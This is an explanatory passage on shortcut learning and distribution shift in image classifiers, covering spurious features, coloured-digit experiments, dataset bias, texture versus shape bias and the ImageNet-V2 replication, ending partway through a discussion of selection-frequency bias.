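# Shortcut Learning and Failure Under Distribution Shift

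## What a shortcut is and how it fails

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to solve a task with a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in their training data. In the standard example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model that detects grass can label cows well but fails when the cow is on a beach. Computer-vision researchers measured the problem in 2011, before neural networks dominated their field, and later work also found it in models for text and medical scans. Shortcut learning is part of the wider subject of distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data on which people test or use it. Accuracy usually falls under such a shift, and shortcuts are one explanation, though not the only one.

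### Training and held-out testing

In supervised training, the simplest setting, a developer collects examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with its correct label. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns the photograph into a score for each possible label. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and the training algorithm changes the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over all the examples. Researchers call this procedure empirical risk minimization, or more plainly, ordinary training. The average loss depends only on the scores and the correct labels, not on which property of the photograph produced the scores.

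A network with enough parameters can memorize its training examples, so developers hold out a random part of the data and measure accuracy on it after training. Because the held-out photographs are a random sample from the source, this held-out accuracy, or in-distribution accuracy, is a fair estimate of accuracy on further photographs from the same source. It does not estimate accuracy on photographs from elsewhere, just as a poll of Danish voters does not measure opinion in Portugal. Measuring this out-of-distribution accuracy requires a second test set, collected from a shifted source.

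The random split also gives the held-out photographs whatever peculiarities the training photographs have. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical collection in which most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. If both shares are 95%, a rule that answers "cow" for green scenes and "camel" for sandy ones scores 95% on held-out photographs but labels every cow on a beach a camel.

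### Passing the test without solving the task

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by which data they work on, using the toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The rule "answer star if any pixel is white" fails even on the training pictures, because both shapes contain white pixels. Other rules fit the training pictures but fail on held-out pictures of the same kind; this is overfitting, and held-out testing catches it. At least three rules work on both sets, one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and one on position. The shape rule is the intended one. The other two are shortcuts, which score well on data like the training data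 but fail when conditions change.

The small network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on these pictures learned to classify them by position. It did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to chance when position no longer indicated the class. The network did generalize to new pictures, but it relied on a property nobody cared about. Shape and position both indicated the class in every training picture, so the data could not determine which one the network would learn, and the result depended partly on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors at every point of a picture, cannot take this shortcut.

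Position is a spurious feature here, meaning an input property that correlates with the label only in some data. Shape is a core feature, which correlates with the label wherever the task is the same. Whether a feature is spurious or core depends on the task. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) give the example of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background is spurious for recognizing the bird but relevant for recognizing the habitat. In their account, even a perfect correlation can be spurious, because spuriousness does not depend on the correlation's strength.

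Spurious correlations also differ in origin. Waterbirds really do appear near water more often than landbirds, so even a perfectly representative sample would contain that correlation. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation is an accident of how the data was collected. More careful sampling would remove it, but the correlation with water would remain unless the collector deliberately made the dataset unrepresentative.

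Shortcut learning is also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to ordinary training. The average loss takes no account of the spurious feature, so when that feature correlates strongly with the label, training doesn't penalize a model for relying on it.

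### The coloured digits

The accuracy lost to a shortcut is easy to calculate in an artificial task that Arjovsky and colleagues built to test their own training method. The task uses MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and the aim is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The researchers gave each image a provisional label based on its digit, then flipped that label with a probability of 25%, so the digit's shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every set. They then coloured the images red for "high" and green for "low", but swapped the colour in a fixed share of each set, so that colour matches the final label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test set. The two training sets are the same size (*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the task, reports 30,000 images in each), so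 colour matches the label 85% of the time across both.

| | First training set | Second training set | Both together | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: follow colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Rule: follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Network after ordinary training, measured | | | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Same, on greyscale images, measured | | | 73.5% | 73.0% |

In 10,000 images drawn equally from the two training sets, shape and colour indicate the same label for 6,750 on average and conflict on the other 3,250. Colour is right in 2,125 of those conflicts and shape in 1,125, so a rule that always follows shape makes 1,000 more errors than one that always follows colour, and its accuracy is 75% rather than 85%. Colour therefore predicts the label with lower average error, and ordinary training selects it. In 10,000 test images, the two conflict 7,000 times and shape is right in 6,750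 of those conflicts, so the colour rule is 65 points less accurate than the shape rule.

The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained scored close to these calculated accuracies. Training accuracy was 87.4%, slightly above the 85% ceiling for any rule that would hold up on new images from the training sources, so the network must have memorized some individual images too. Test accuracy was 17.1%, far worse than a coin toss but above the 10% that following colour alone would give, so the network did not follow colour in every case. The greyscale network, which had no colour to use, was almost as accurate at test as in training.

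Testing on a held-out sample from the two training sets would have wrongly favoured the colour rule, which would again be ten points more accurate than shape. Comparing the two sets suggests that colour is less reliable, because its accuracy changes from 80% to 90% while that of shape stays the same. Mixing the sets before splitting them removes this information, and Arjovsky and colleagues object to standard practice for this reason. The handwriting in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled it so that training and test images had similar mixes of writers.

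In this example, colour predicts the labels better than shape only because a quarter of the labels are wrong. With clean labels, the shape rule would make no errors and colour could not improve accuracy. Shortcuts can also arise without label noise. In the star and moon pictures, shape predicted the label perfectly, but the network still learned position. A network can learn a shortcut because the shortcut predicts better than the core feature in the training data, or because it is easier to learn even though it predicts no better. Jiang and colleagues discuss the second tendency as simplicity bias.

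### From dataset bias to camera traps

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, took 1,000 images from each of twelve popular image collections and trained a simple classifier to name the collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, even though most of the collections were meant to be varied samples of the visible world and should have been hard to tell apart. When the images were cropped to show only cars, a classifier still named the right one of five collections 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, for instance, and ImageNet tended to include racing cars.

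They then measured how this affects recognition. For each of six collections, they trained a classifier to find images that contain a car, then tested it on its own collection and on the other five. They scored it by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images with cars ahead of the rest. The score averaged 53.4 on the classifier's own collection and 27.5 on the others. The size of this drop is an imperfect measure of the effect, because the collections also differ in difficulty. For "person", the classifiers from PASCAL VOC and ImageNet scored higher on the other collections than on their own, because two of the others were very easy. Comparing classifiers on the same test collection avoids this problem. On each of the six, for both cars and persons, the classifier trained on that collection beat the average of the other five. None of these classifiers was a deep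 neural network, so the weakness predates deep learning.

Bigger collections have not made the game harder. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) played it with three huge collections of web images and a modern network, which named the right source for 84.7% of held-out images, against 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they drew several pretend collections at random from a single real one, and the network found no pattern that carried over to new images, so the differences between the real collections are genuine. These differences may not do any harm, because a network that can tell two sources apart may still recognize cars equally well in both. The game remains a common measuring tool, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists uses of it on emotion recognition, licence plates and brain scans.

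Wildlife cameras provide better evidence of harm under controlled conditions. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. A camera trap stays in one place and fires when something warm moves, so the background hardly changes and no photographer picks the view. The researchers trained a network on images from ten locations, then tested it on images from other days at those locations and from nine new locations. The region and species were the same, and the overall mix of species was similar. Error rose from 19.06% at the familiar locations to 41.04% at the new ones.

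The background is the obvious possible cause, so Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animals and trained again. Error fell to 8.14% at familiar places and 19.56% at new ones. Although most of the background was gone, the relative rise in error between familiar and new places was 140%, compared with 115% on the full images. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also vary from place to place, and the experiment does not separate their effects. It therefore demonstrates a failure under distribution shift but does not show which shortcut, if any, caused it. Training on more images of the same places helped little. Accuracy at new places was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the same images with camera-trap pictures from the African savanna to test models across continents.

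### Natural and synthetic shift, and the disputed question

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if somebody altered existing images to make the test. The new camera-trap locations are a natural shift. The recoloured digits are a synthetic shift, as are photographs with added noise, blur or artificial fog. With a synthetic shift, the experimenter knows exactly what changed and can apply the same change to any image, which is why the error caused by the colour rule can be calculated without testing a model. A natural shift changes many things at once and nobody has a full list of them, but it is the kind that occurs when a model is in use.

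Robustness is hard to measure under either kind of shift. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first. Ranking models by their shifted scores alone would credit the second with robustness that may only reflect its higher overall accuracy. The size of the drop is also a poor measure, because a model that guesses at random loses no accuracy.

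Taori and colleagues therefore compare a model with others that have the same in-distribution accuracy and no special treatment for robustness. If ordinary models that score 90% on the standard test usually score 76% on the shifted one, the second model is as robust as expected.

Researchers disagree about whether any training method, network design or change in training data can make a model more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts. If nothing can, the way to recognize cows on beaches more accurately is to get better at recognizing cows in general. A method that raises both scores along the usual line makes the model more accurate but not more robust by this comparison.

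## Texture bias and the view that networks learn the wrong features

If models fail under shift because they have learned the wrong features, a model with better features should be more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the best-known case that networks learn the wrong features. They argued that convolutional networks recognize objects mainly by surface texture, such as fur or elephant skin, while people recognize them by shape. Noise, rain and snow disturb fine texture but leave an object's shape largely intact, so a network that depends on texture should fail in conditions that people handle easily.

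### The cat with elephant skin

Brendel and Bethge had already found evidence against what most researchers had assumed, that a network assembles edges into parts and parts into whole objects. They built networks that could use only small patches of an image and not the way the patches fit together. One such network used patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which can show fur but not a dog. It still had the right class among its first five guesses for 70.0% of test photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, the standard network in this line of work, reached 92.9%.

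People did much better than networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which remove texture, but the networks may have done worse because they were trained on photographs and these kinds of images were unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images in which shape and texture conflict. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a crowd of bottles, three for each category. They kept only pictures that all four test networks classified correctly. They then combined the pictures into 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat covered in elephant skin, using a style-transfer algorithm, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another.

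Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories, under instructions that favoured neither cue. The networks classified the same images. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The calculation excludes answers that match neither cue and images whose shape and texture come from the same category. People scored 95.9%. Among the networks, AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. When the researchers told another group of people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, they still showed a substantial shape bias.

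### Training on painted photographs

To test whether the networks' preference could change, Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered each ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the new dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer indicates the class, but shape mostly survives. The 9-pixel patch network scored only 10.0% when trained and tested on these images, which confirms that local texture was no longer enough. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached a shape bias of 81%, so the network's design does not force it to rely on texture.

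The network trained on stylized images also seemed to transfer better. It had the right class among its first five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, whereas a network trained on ordinary photographs managed 16.4% on stylized ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the stylized training started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

The stylized-trained network was also more accurate than the ordinary one on photographs with added noise, altered contrast and most other distortions, with the exception of blur. All of these distortions were absent from its training data. A second test used ImageNet-C, which applies fifteen kinds of computed corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Training a network on a mixture of stylized and ordinary photographs lowered the average corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3. After further training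 on ordinary photographs alone, this network was slightly more accurate on ordinary test photographs than the standard one (76.7% against 76.1%), but its corruption error rose to 73.8.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded from this that relying on shape makes a network robust, and they offered the same explanation for the robustness of human vision. The result is some of the best evidence for the wrong-features view, because the same network design switched to shape when trained on images in which texture was useless, and it then coped with distortions absent from its training data.

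One result in their appendix fits this conclusion badly. Training on stylized images alone gave the shape bias of 81%, yet the corruption error was 77.3, no better than the ordinary network's 76.7. The stylized network did better on noise but worse on most kinds of blur and on changes of brightness. Its accuracy on clean photographs was also lower (60.2% against 76.1%), so the corruptions reduced its accuracy by less. But the large reduction in corruption error came from training on the mixture.

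### A preference for simple features

Ordinary photographs also contain shape information, so the preference for texture needs an explanation. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that texture is sufficient for ImageNet and may be easier to learn, so a network has little need to learn anything else. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested a general form of this idea called simplicity bias, the preference of networks for simple rules. Many researchers had credited this preference with helping networks generalize.

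Shah and colleagues made images by placing a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST above a photograph of a car or truck from CIFAR-10. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the class. The digits are easier to tell apart, but GoogLeNet was still right 95.4% of the time when given only the photographs.

Four different networks trained on the joined images all reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half they used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image chosen at random. Replacing the photograph left the networks' scores for the two classes essentially unchanged, while replacing the digit made the scores unrelated to the class. The networks had ignored the photograph completely, though it would have given the right answer almost every time.

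In the coloured-digits task, networks followed colour because it predicted the training labels better than shape did. Simplicity bias can also make networks favour a less predictive feature. Shah and colleagues built an artificial dataset with a simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and several complex features that each allowed 100%. Small networks learned the complex features perfectly when the simple one was absent, but when it was present, they relied on it alone and reached only about 95% accuracy on test data. Averaging several networks did not fix the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it.

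These results depend on data whose designers chose the features and determined which was simpler. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, which nobody can count for "texture" and "shape" in a photograph. They conjectured that their results extend to real data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attributed the reliance on partly artificial data to the lack of a general definition of a feature. They gave a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

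### The training data as the cause

Texture does not seem to be simply easier than shape for these networks to learn. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) compared how well networks learn each one when it alone determines the answer. They used figures from psychology in which many copies of a small letter form a large one, such as an H made of S's. The large letter stands for shape and the small one for texture, and the two differ only in scale. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less time to learn the large letter.

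This shows that convolutional networks have no particular difficulty with shape. The result is consistent with the findings of Shah and colleagues, whose networks had two usable cues, whereas the labels in the letter task made one cue useless. But it weakens the inference from simplicity bias to texture bias, because it provides no evidence that texture is simpler than shape.

Hermann and colleagues found that one cause of texture bias is the way developers prepare training photographs. Developers usually train networks on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the image. A small crop of a dog still shows fur but may cut off most of the outline, so shape becomes a less reliable guide than texture. When the researchers cropped around the centre instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Randomly varying colour, blur and noise during training raised shape bias further.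 Combining these changes with larger crops and longer training raised it to 62.2% without any painted images. Network design and training objective had smaller effects.

With the changed training images and longer training, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, while accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the same classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. Higher ordinary accuracy cannot explain the gain on sketches, so this is some evidence that changing the training images can improve robustness independently of ordinary accuracy. It is less clear whether shape bias was responsible. Colour changes alone raised sketch accuracy to 28.1%, more than two thirds of the total gain, but raised shape bias only from 19.5% to 25.8%. Stronger changes and longer training later raised shape bias from 48.7% to 62.2%, while sketch accuracy fell slightly, from 30.9% to 30.5%.

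### Whether shape bias brings robustness

Stylized training makes texture uninformative, but it also augments the data by showing the network far more varied images. Either change could explain the gain in robustness. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two by training on edge maps, which are line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. Edge maps keep shape and remove texture without adding variety of style.

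The researchers used 20 ImageNet classes and a small network, ResNet-18. Except in the baseline, they trained it first on the altered images and then on both altered images and ordinary photographs. They then counted its answers on 100 cue-conflict images and measured its average accuracy under the fifteen corruptions of ImageNet-C. The shape-bias column here is calculated from their counts.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy under corruption |
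|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary photographs only) | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Edge maps more than tripled the network's shape bias but left it slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on corrupted images. The blended images gave the best accuracy under corruption, with the lowest shape bias of any altered set. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

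Part of their argument depends on how one measures shape bias. They describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the stylized one because it gave more shape answers, 46 against 34. By the ratio that Geirhos and colleagues defined, the stylized network is more shape-biased, 94% against 75%, because it gave almost no texture answers. The conclusion holds under either measure, since it also rests on the comparison between edge maps and ordinary photographs and on the result for blended images. A hundred images is a small sample, but the researchers also extended the findings to 200 classes and to larger networks.

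All these networks were about 87% accurate on clean photographs, so the 13 points that stylized training added on corrupted images are more than clean accuracy would predict, though only for synthetic shift.

### The developmental visual diet

A newer training method has revived the case for training networks to rely on shape. Newborns see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world, and their vision sharpens over years. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) turns decades of measurements of human sight, from birth to the age of 25, into a schedule for training images. Early in training, the network gets images with heavy blur, little colour and no faint detail. The images gradually become normal, with each pass through the training data standing for one, two or four months of life, depending on the version.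 All testing uses normal, sharp images.

On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, a ResNet-50 with standard training had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version of the diet tuned for accuracy raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the version tuned for shape reached 0.90, the score that Lu and colleagues cite for four-year-old children. A network can therefore have a high shape bias without losing accuracy, though the two versions with the highest shape bias did lose some.

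Removing faint detail, which imitates infants' poor contrast sensitivity, had the largest effect. On its own it raised shape bias to 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone. The order of the images also mattered, since a network trained on the same range of degraded images in shuffled order ended with a clearly lower shape bias than one trained in the order of human visual development.

The balanced network was about twice as accurate as the standard one under severe noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on poor-quality images, such as heavily compressed JPEGs. Under one standard adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an image to mislead the network, accuracy at the strongest setting rose from 11% to 39%. The balanced network was less accurate than the standard one on ordinary images, so better ordinary accuracy cannot explain these gains.

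These results do not show that shape bias caused the robustness. The diet is a strong form of augmentation, as stylized training was, and blur appears in both the training schedule and the tests. Lu and colleagues point out that contrast sensitivity contributed most to both shape bias and robustness. This is consistent with a causal link, but it would also happen if removing faint detail increased each separately. A test that raised shape bias while holding variety fixed, as an equivalent of the edge-map test, would be more informative. The corruptions and attacks are also all synthetic.

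### Doubts about the images themselves

All these shape-bias scores come from cue-conflict images, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the images do not measure what researchers think they do. Some outlines of the texture's source remain visible in the images, although style transfer was supposed to supply texture without shape. Across classes, networks' accuracy on the texture cue also rose and fell with their accuracy on pure outlines, which should not happen if the texture cue contained no shape.

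The balance between shape and texture also varies across images. In some, the texture hides the shape, as when elephant skin covers a keyboard. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. The viewers may partly account for the low texture figure, since people in the 2018 study also found it hard to ignore shape when told to.

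The ratio also doesn't show how often a network recognizes either shapes or textures. A network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the right shape for 4% of cue-conflict images and the right texture for 21%, so the score leaves out three quarters of their answers. Shape bias may also rise only because a network has become worse at recognizing textures. When Kim and colleagues stored networks' numbers at progressively lower precision, shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose while ordinary accuracy fell.

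Their replacement test shows each cue separately, using 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes are recognizable mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score depends on how high the network ranks the right class among all its classes. ResNet-50's texture preference on this test is 0.49, almost an even balance, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues cite a similar finding by Burgert and colleagues (2025), that ResNet-50 does not depend strongly on texture.

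The new test, though, measures how well a network can use each cue when the other is missing, while the old one measures which cue it follows when the two conflict. A network could be equally good at using both cues and still follow texture in a conflict. Kim and colleagues' criticism of the old images is also stronger than their case for the new ones. One way they validated their test was to check that training methods expected to favour shape scored higher on it, which assumes some of what the test is meant to find out.

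### Large models

Lu and colleagues put the usual shape bias of neural networks at 0.2 to 0.4, whatever their size or training data, but Kim and colleagues measured larger models that do not fit that range. They tested three versions of OpenCLIP, which learns from two billion captioned web images, and three of DINOv2, which learns from 142 million unlabelled images. On the cue-conflict images, all three DINOv2 models and one OpenCLIP model chose shape significantly more often than texture, and the other two OpenCLIP models showed no significant preference. On the replacement test, all six preferred shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) still found a texture preference in standard classifiers trained on a reduced ImageNet, and a shift towards shape when a language model guided the training. Models that learn from very large collections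 therefore seem less biased towards texture than the networks of 2018.

Results were less favourable on a harder test used by Lu and colleagues, in which the elements of a scene together form one of 16 simple shapes. Even when told to look for the hidden shape, GPT-4o identified it in 15.2% of images, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures do not describe current systems. A ResNet-50 trained with the shape-tuned version of the diet identified 36.2%, while one trained on stylized images identified only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias. A high score on cue-conflict images evidently does not guarantee that a network can recognize an overall form.

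### Which of the original claims stand

The 2018 finding that people follow shape and standard ImageNet networks mostly follow texture on cue-conflict images still holds. The size of the difference is specific to those images and is not a general measure of how much networks depend on texture. Geirhos and colleagues themselves found a weaker texture bias when they filled plain silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer. Their claim that the bias comes from the training data and not from the network's design has held up well, and cropping is now among the known causes. Training on a mix of stylized and ordinary images does make networks more robust to synthetic corruption, but the explanation that shape bias produces this robustness has failed its most direct test.

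Some networks have already learned useful features but give them too little weight, so the idea that networks learn the wrong features needs amending. Hermann and colleagues extracted more information about shape from the later layers of ImageNet networks than the networks' answers reflected. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs, froze its pattern detectors and retrained only the few parameters that rescale their outputs. Retraining on stylized images raised the network's shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400, and retraining on blurred images raised its accuracy under blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. This is not yet a remedy for unknown shifts, because the researchers retrained the network on the same kind of blur they tested it on.

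## Rebuilt test sets and the accuracy drops they revealed

The comparisons so far treat accuracy on the ordinary test set as a fair measure of how well a model handles data like its training data. By 2019 there was reason to doubt this for the best-known image datasets, because researchers had spent almost a decade choosing network designs and settings by their scores on the same test images. This can lead to adaptive overfitting, in which a model scores well on those particular images because its developers kept whatever raised the score. To check for this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that resembled the old ones as closely as possible (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Every model they tested was less accurate on the new images.

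### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. Its makers picked them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures searchable by keyword. Recht and colleagues traced the CIFAR-10 pictures back to their keywords and drew new pictures from the same keywords in the same proportions. Matching the keywords matters because the most common one for airplanes was "stealth bomber", and a stealth bomber looks nothing like a civilian plane. One researcher took the role of the students who had labelled the original pictures and selected about 9,000 candidates, which a second researcher reviewed. The final set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 pictures and contains no near-duplicates of the old ones.

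For ImageNet, the researchers rebuilt the validation set, the 50,000 photographs on which most papers report accuracy. Nearly all of these came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they searched Flickr for the name and synonyms of each class. They collected photographs from the year beginning on 11 July 2012, the day after the final release of the ImageNet data, and added a second year for classes that ran short. They chose this later period because ImageNet might already have used the best photographs from the original one, although reusing the original period would have avoided any change over time. They sorted results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might depend on models trained on ImageNet. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

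Many of these images did not show the right object, so the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, as ImageNet's makers had done. Each worker saw the definition of a class and a grid of 48 images, and selected those that belonged to the class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained old validation images, so the researchers could measure old and new images under the same conditions. For each class, they sorted the old images into five bands of selection frequency, then drew ten new images from those bands in the same proportions.

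The resulting 10,000 images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old ones. Before running any model on them, the researchers inspected every image and replaced unsuitable ones. These replacements raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about four points, so they did not cause the drop. The finished set is called ImageNet-V2.

### Lower scores in almost the same order

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. These are some of the models:

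| Test set and model | Old images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, a VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, weakest model (not a deep network) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The ranking hardly changed. None of the 34 CIFAR-10 models moved by more than four places, and a model's old accuracy predicted its new accuracy well through a straight line:

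CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

On the CIFAR-10 line, a model that scores 90% on the old test scores about 79% on the new pictures, and one that scores 95% scores about 88%. A gain of five points on the old test corresponds to a gain of more than eight on the new one. Recht and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial attacks. It fell almost exactly on the line, so this training had made it no more robust to the shift than its accuracy on the old test predicted.

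### Three possible causes

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. Each test set is a sample from a source, meaning the much larger supply of images that the same collection process could have produced. A model's drop is then the sum of three differences:

- the adaptivity gap, which is accuracy on the old test set minus accuracy on the old source;
- the distribution gap, which is accuracy on the old source minus accuracy on the new source;
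- the sampling gap, which is accuracy on the new source minus accuracy on the new test set.

Sampling error is too small to explain the drop. With 10,000 images, measured accuracy should be within about one percentage point of the true value 95% of the time.

The adaptivity gap is the part of the accuracy drop due to overfitting to the old test set. Later models came from more rounds of tuning, so if tuning had mostly fitted them to the old images, their gains would have carried over only partly to new ones. The line would then have a slope below 1 or flatten out among the best models, but both fitted slopes are above 1. Recht and colleagues accept that this doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by about the same amount, because an equal loss would leave the slope unchanged.

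A further experiment makes an equal loss less likely. The researchers trained ResNet-50 five more times, each time holding out a different 50,000 of the original training images and adding the old validation images to the training data. The network's top five predictions included the right class for about 92.6% of the held-out images each time, compared with 92.5% for the old validation set and 84.7% for ImageNet-V2. The old validation images were evidently no easier for the network than other old images. This check is not conclusive, because developers may also have tuned their designs to the training images.

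The slope is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a test set that is harder for every model can produce a slope above 1 by itself. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each classifier has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. A classifier's accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

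where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applying the inverse of Φ to an accuracy puts it on the probit scale. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier loses the same amount on this scale. In percentage points, a very accurate classifier loses less, because few of its correct answers were close calls.

The measured drops fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 percentage points and the weakest lost 15.4, but on the probit scale their drops are similar, at 0.45 and 0.50. On ImageNet, the best network's probit drop is 0.36 and AlexNet's is 0.31. Recht and colleagues took the slopes above 1 to mean that robustness improves with accuracy, but on the probit scale the better models have little or no advantage. Their argument that overfitting does not grow with each generation of models still holds, because growing overfitting should have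 made the best models lose clearly more.

### Selection frequency and difficulty

Recht and colleagues ruled out sampling error and considered overfitting unlikely, so they attributed most of the drop to the distribution gap. To show how sensitive accuracy is to the choice of images, they drew two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidate images, using only those that more workers had selected.

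| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old set |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images (ImageNet-V2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected the image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three test sets come from Flickr, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. Yet the choice of images changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

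The large effect of selection frequency does not explain why models scored lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the old set, since both sets have the same selection frequency. Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in how people had judged the images caused the drop. On CIFAR-10, any such difference was too subtle for a network to learn from 3,200 pictures, as a network trained to tell old pictures from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

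### Why matching on a noisy measure selects harder images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would select an image, so some images score too high by chance. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images for quality, while the new candidates came straight from a search and included many poor ones. High scores among the new candidates were therefore more often due to chance.

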